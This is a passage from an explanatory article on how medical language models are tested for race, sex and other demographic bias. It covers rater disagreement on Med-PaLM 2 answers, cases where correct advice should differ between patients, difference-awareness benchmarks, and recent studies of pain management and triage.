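| Physicians | 8% | 2% |
| Health equity experts | 22% | 8% |
| Public | 43% | 21% |

The failure rate of the same answers therefore ranges from 2% to 43%, depending on who rates them and how the tester combines the ratings. Members of the public aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, compared with 22% for those aged 65 and over. Black participants reported bias more often than white participants.

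The members of each group did not agree much among themselves either. Physicians reported bias in only 8% of ratings, so two physicians reporting it at random at that rate would agree about 85% of the time (0.92² + 0.08²). Two physicians rating the same answer actually agreed about 87% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.09 for physicians, 0.12 for equity experts and 0.02 for the public.

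Pfohl and colleagues argue that low agreement need not mean poor ratings, because people with different training and experience notice different things. This explanation is plausible for stereotypes and omissions, but it cannot explain missed factual errors. In one answer, Med-PaLM 2 repeated the false belief that Black people have thicker skin than white people. Only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts reported bias in the answer, so a majority vote would not have flagged it. Physicians and equity experts typically spent little more than a minute on each item, so fatigue or haste may partly explain the missed errors.

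Human raters find faults that an automated comparison misses, but they also miss some. A tester looking for faults should therefore examine every answer that any rater flags. Comparing two models requires a more stable measure, such as the average over many raters.

### Why the failure rate does not apply to ordinary questions

Equity experts found bias in 12.6% of answers to EquityMedQA questions and in 3.0% of answers to health questions that consumers commonly search for. The gap is what the design should produce, since many of the adversarial questions descend from answers that a rater had already called biased. If 5% of the questions that people put to a medical chatbot resembled EquityMedQA and the rest resembled the common searches, the overall rate would be

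0.05 × 12.6% + 0.95 × 3.0% ≈ 3.5%

Nobody knows the real mixture, and the 3.0% applies only to Med-PaLM 2 with one prompt, which included an instruction not to give answers biased by race, gender or location. The collection may also miss other models' weaknesses, because the researchers built some of the questions from Med-PaLM 2's failures.

### When the right answer differs between patients

One EquityMedQA question is about a Black patient in intensive care who is increasingly breathless, although the pulse oximeter (a blood oxygen monitor) steadily shows 98%. A good answer would mention that pulse oximeters tend to read too high on darker skin, and would suggest measuring the oxygen in a blood sample. This warning would be less relevant to a white patient.

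A simplified example shows how this can affect a paired test. Suppose a hospital gives patients oxygen when their saturation falls below 92%, and the monitor shows 93% for two patients, one Black and one white. The white patient's reading is correct, but the Black patient's true level is 90%, so only the Black patient needs oxygen.

| The model's advice | "Same answer for everyone" | What the patients need |
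|---|---|---|
| Trust both readings | Pass | Fail, because the Black patient goes without oxygen |
| Take blood from the Black patient only | Fail | Pass |
| Take blood from both patients | Pass | Pass, with one unnecessary test |
| Take blood from the white patient only | Fail | Fail |

The test oracle that suits a loan application would pass the dangerous advice in the first row and fail the sound advice in the second. It does work for the patient with back pain, because being gay has no bearing on a strained back. No single rule covers both cases, so someone with medical knowledge has to decide for each question whether the answers should differ.

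The third rating form was meant to handle this, as its first question is whether the ideal answers differ. Physicians agreed only weakly on that question (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28), and equity experts agreed no better than chance (−0.07). If experts cannot agree on whether two patients should get the same advice, they have no firm basis for calling a difference biased. Some of the disagreement may come from the pairs themselves. One pair is about breast cancer risk for a white woman and for a Black man, so it changes both race and sex, though only sex makes a large difference to the risk.

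Medical opinion also changes, so a tester who uses current practice as the standard for correct answers will approve some differences between groups that doctors later abandon. Older formulas for estimating kidney function gave Black patients a higher result than other patients with the same blood test. The formulas now recommended leave race out, but most raters did not report bias when Med-PaLM 2 described the older ones as better.

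### Models that ought to recognise differences

The same problem affects tests of language models in general. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They built eight benchmarks in which half of the questions call for treating two groups differently and half for treating them alike. One question asks which headgear a shop with a no-headwear rule may forbid a job applicant to wear. US law generally requires employers to accommodate religious practice, so the shop may forbid a baseball cap but not a hijab.

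Their DiffAware score is the share of the first half that a model gets right by picking the correct group:

DiffAware = correct group chosen ÷ all questions where the groups differ

A model that always treats both groups alike scores 0, and one that guesses among the three possible answers scores about a third. A second score, CtxtAware, penalises a model for separating groups on questions where it should not, so that always picking out a group is no solution. Wang and colleagues tested ten models and found that greater general ability did not reliably help. Instructions to avoid bias could make a model worse at recognising real differences. The instruction in Med-PaLM 2's prompt could have had the same effect, although nobody appears to have tested this.

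Wang and colleagues separate questions of fact, such as what the law requires, from questions of value, such as which group should benefit from extra recruitment. Someone who opposes affirmative action will reject their "correct" answers to the questions of value, so they advise users to choose the benchmarks that fit their purpose and not to average scores across them. Many medical questions are, at least in principle, questions of fact. But none of the eight benchmarks is about medicine, so the scores do not show how often a model would miss a clinically important difference.

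A model may have the relevant knowledge and still score low. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models default to equal treatment because they have to identify a difference and decide what follows from it in a single step. Its remedy is a prompt that has the model identify which differences matter before making a decision. This prompt did significantly better than one-step prompts across four benchmarks and ten models. The same approach might help a medical model with the oximeter case, and a tester could use it to find out whether the model lacked the fact or failed to apply it.

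### Do the disparities persist in newer models?

Findings vary with the patient attribute and the decision being tested. GPT-5, released in 2025, did no better than GPT-4o in Omar and colleagues' test, but results published in 2026 on race and sex are more reassuring.

Minority patients in the United States receive less treatment for pain than white patients, and a 2021 question set called Q-Pain had shown that answers from GPT-2 and GPT-3 differed between combinations of race and gender. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models, some with several settings, on Q-Pain's 50 cases and six of their own. Each case had eight versions, covering four races and two sexes, with the patient's identity either stated or suggested by a name. They compared the white man's version with each of the other seven.

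None of their 1,386 comparisons on this panel was significant after a false-discovery correction. On a 0-to-10 pain scale, the results ruled out a gap as large as one point in every comparison. The estimates for opioids were less precise. In a smaller first study of four models, Young and Matthews could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. One model configuration gave the white man the high opioid dose in 6% of responses, and another did so in 93%.

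The number of cases limits what such a test can detect, however many times the models answer. With six cases, even if all six differences point the same way, the p-value cannot fall below 2/64, or 0.031, which is too high to remain significant after correction for seven comparisons. The conclusion therefore rests mainly on the 50 Q-Pain cases. Young and Matthews also measured how often a model changes its answer to an identical prompt, which the 2024 version of the Mount Sinai study did not. They cite research in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of such repeats, and in 17.9% of those about caution with controlled drugs. Random variation could explain many individual changes, but probably not a consistent rise of 0.3 in mental health referrals.

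Other recent results fall in between. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* covers 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave women slightly better prognoses than men, by 0.043 on a five-point scale, while GPT-5.4 showed no effect of sex. Claude's difference is statistically detectable but probably too small to change anyone's treatment. The effects look larger in emergency triage. Young and Matthews report that in their earlier audit, changing a patient's gender changed the decisions of five proprietary models in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases.

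These findings are compatible. Even in Omar and colleagues' 2024 results, race had a small effect on urgency, while housing status and sexual orientation had large effects on mental health referrals. A test limited to race and sex, like the one on pain, would have missed the largest disparities. Young and Matthews also tested mostly small or older models, so their result does not show how the strongest models of late 2026 behave.

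### Checks against patient outcomes

A difference in advice harms patients only if it makes their care worse, and it is not obvious which differences do. If a model rates a Black patient's case as more urgent, the patient may see a doctor sooner or undergo an unnecessary procedure. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), a study of children's emergencies, therefore counts undertriage (too little urgency) separately from overtriage (too much).

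To decide which of the two has occurred, a tester needs a reliable record of how ill the patient was. The hospital's own triage level, the obvious source, may be wrong. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* points out that in one widely used US dataset, these levels are nurses' first assessments, which are prone to mistakes. These assessments could also contain the bias the tester is looking for.

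Patient outcomes are better evidence, and Young and Matthews describe a triage audit that used them. When the audit changed details of a case, the models moved patients in the queue in harmful ways because of homelessness, psychiatric history, substance use, age or frequent earlier visits, but not because of race, language or insurance. This result supports the concern about unhoused patients in the Mount Sinai study and suggests that the small racial differences there may do less damage.

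Even that audit applied models to past cases, so no patient's care depended on the advice. A doctor might ignore a needless mental health referral, or might accept it and stop looking for a physical cause. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their ratings how a deployed model would affect health. In April 2025 Mount Sinai said its researchers planned to pilot models in hospitals to measure the models' effect on care.
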